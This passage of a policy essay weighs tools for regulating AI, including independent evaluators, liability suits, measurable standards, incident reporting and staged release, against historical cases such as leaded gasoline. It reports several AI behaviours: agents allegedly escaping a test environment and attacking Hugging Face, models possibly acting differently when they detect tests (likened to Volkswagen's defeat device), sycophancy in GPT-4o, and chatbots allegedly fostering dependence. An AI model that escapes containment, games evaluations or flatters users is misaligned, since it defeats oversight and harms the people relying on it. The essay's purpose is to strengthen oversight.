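Redaction limits what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*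 (2026) adds that Anthropic may already have crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing methods for faster AI research would be harmful if speed is the danger. But the company is deciding how much evidence about itself outsiders can see. METR could at least disclose that important evidence was missing, while readers of the Bureau of Mines report in 1924 had no such notice.

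Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. This partly addresses the complaint about closeness but not the one about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and only a law could give AI evaluators the same standing.

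Access also varies between companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Evaluators inside a lab can examine a model but learn much less about how it affects its users. To study those effects, researchers need users' conversations and a way to follow people over time. European law lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but American law gives them no such general right. Chats are more private than posts, which is a good reason to ask for consent. Under Meta's settlement with the states, a research foundation will receive data from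 users who agree, and this is a possible template for AI.

### Liability

Lawsuits did little about smog, but they forced Meta to hand over its internal research and eventually to change its apps.

The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's words were protected speech. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT in a way that fostered dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility.

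Section 230 is less of an obstacle for families who sue chatbot companies over a death than for people who sue social media companies, because a chatbot composes its own answers. The families still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is hard when a teenager was already in distress. If a case settles, the court doesn't decide that question, so it remains open for later cases.

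California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 concerns a different kind of harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack had lasted about two and a half days.

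California's case against OpenAI relies on the old legal ideas of public nuisance (an activity that interferes with the safety of a whole community) and unfair business practice (which includes misleading the public). To win on the second, California has to show that OpenAI's assurances about strict control differed from the facts, but it doesn't need to put a figure on the damage. The states used a similar approach against Meta. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also makes the economic argument about externalities that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

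OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the harm was foreseeable, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee than one that only one company has.

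Liability works badly for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose better containment costs $300 million and removes a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. This precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a company with assets of $20 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $200 million to its owners, and they would skip it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers would have little data for setting the price.

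### Measurable standards that force invention

In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars, which no car then on sale could achieve. Within five years, most new American cars had catalytic converters.

The order worked partly because inspectors could measure the result. A technician ran the car through a fixed sequence of speeds, collected the exhaust and measured the pollutants in grams per mile. Chemists had already linked those pollutants to smog, so lower emissions meant cleaner air. Engineers could choose any method of reducing them.

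An equivalent rule for chatbots might limit sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' test, leading models took the writer's side in 51 percent of quarrels where the writer was in the wrong. A 90 percent cut would allow about 5 percent. But a chatbot could meet that limit by always blaming the writer, so the test would also need a set of quarrels in which the writer was right. Examiners would have to keep both sets secret and replace them often, or developers could train on the answers.

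Even a good test may not predict how a model behaves outside it. Volkswagen exploited this weakness in exhaust testing with software that recognised the official test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. A language model may behave differently under test even if nobody planned it, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limit of its own assessment that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

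Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes all 10,000 of an examiner's tests, the examiner can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a product with 500 million users who each have one conversation a week could still fail about 150,000 times a week.

Testers also disagree about what to test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An official who tests only the model may therefore miss what it can do when combined with that software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

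Safeguards are easier to measure than a model's intentions. An inspector can check whether a test environment connects to the internet, how long a company takes to notice that an agent has left it, and how quickly staff can shut the agent down. A legislature could set limits for these now and tighten them on a schedule. Such limits would have addressed what allegedly went wrong before the Hugging Face attack, but they would not address flattery or loneliness.

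### Incident reports, recalls and staged release

Since 1966 American carmakers have had to tell owners about safety defects. AI companies have disclosed a good deal voluntarily. For instance, in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a gap in the filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but outsiders learned of it about four months after it ended.

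Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law with a 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and other categories require either catastrophic risk or harm. A break-in that hurts nobody may therefore go unreported, although near misses are often the most useful incidents to report because people can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Under a wider definition, companies that fear lawsuits may stop writing things down, and officials could receive more trivial reports than they can handle. Aviation regulators reduce the risk that mistakes go unrecorded by offering some protection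 to people who report their own.

When a car is recalled, the manufacturer has to write to owners about the defect. A company can withdraw a chatbot model quickly, but when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it had no similar duty to tell people who had asked for advice that week that the answers might have been unreliable.

Staged release tries to find defects while few people can be hurt. Utah began such a trial in October 2026 with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how supervision loosens:

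| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit matters as much as the stages, because even a stage with no serious errors leaves some risk. A clean record over 100 patients would rule out only an error rate above about 3 percent, and over 500 patients, one above about 0.6 percent. Those rates may be tolerable for acne cream but would be alarming for heart drugs. If Utah extends the scheme to riskier medicines, it should also lengthen the stages.

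Staged release works for harms that show up quickly in the people being monitored. A one-year trial of leaded gasoline in one city would have found no harm. Staged release also doesn't help with harm done before release, or with a model whose weights a developer has published.

### Matching the tool to what people knew

Each tool deals with a different failure, so the four degrees of foresight help to show which one a case needs.

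| What people knew | Tools that fit | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | Staged release, incident reports, products that are easy to withdraw | Effects of years of chatbot use, if they prove harmful |
| The makers could have known but did not look | Required tests before release, liability for negligence | Flattery in GPT-4o |
| Outsiders warned and were overruled | A regulator that can block a product, standards with deadlines | A disaster of the kind that researchers now predict |
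| The makers knew and did not say | Outside research, disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers, lawsuits | California's claim that OpenAI misled the public |

Real cases can fail to fit a single row of the table. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped before the attack. Better monitoring would help if staff missed the signs, but if they saw them and carried on, the company needed somebody with the authority to stop the test.

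Better forecasting, which people often call for after a technological surprise, could help with the first two rows, since testers could use a good forecast to decide where to look. It would have done little for the older harms once someone had identified them, because a good forecast already existed. The officials who received William Mansfield Clark's letter had no power to act on it, so a second letter to them would not have helped.

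Sycophancy is a more recent example. Researchers had published the mechanism and a test for it by 2023, so in 2025 OpenAI needed a rule requiring someone to run the test and act on the result, rather than a better forecast.

### The cost of acting too early

Early rules can do harm as well. Britain's red flag law held back cars, although it wasn't written for them. Clumsy rules can also reduce public support for better ones later. American drivers hated the seat belt interlock so much that Congress banned it.

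Delaying a technology also harms the people it would have helped. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a needless year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Nobody could identify the victims, so the harm would be easy to underestimate, much as leaded gasoline looked harmless because the IQ loss in individual children went unnoticed.

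A regulator therefore has to weigh how likely a warning is to be right. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year in lost benefits and would prevent a harm that, if real, costs $5 billion a year. If only 13 percent of warnings are right, as in the earlier invented example, the rule prevents an average of $650 million of harm a year, which is less than it costs. If a warning with a proposed mechanism and supporting evidence has a 54 percent chance of being right, the rule prevents an average of $2.7 billion a year, which is more than it costs.

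Permanent harms strengthen the case for early action, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse the damage lead does to a child. However, a bad rule may stay in place because industries adapt to it and come to depend on it, and a company that has paid for compliance may want its rivals to pay as well. An expiry date would force legislators to review the evidence.

Regulators can often commission an independent study instead of banning a technology or doing nothing. A study is far less expensive than a needless ban or a harm left unchecked, and it can strengthen a weak warning or rule it out. In 1922 a Public Health Service official objected to testing leaded gasoline because the experiments might take a year, and Americans went on to burn the fuel for more than seventy years.
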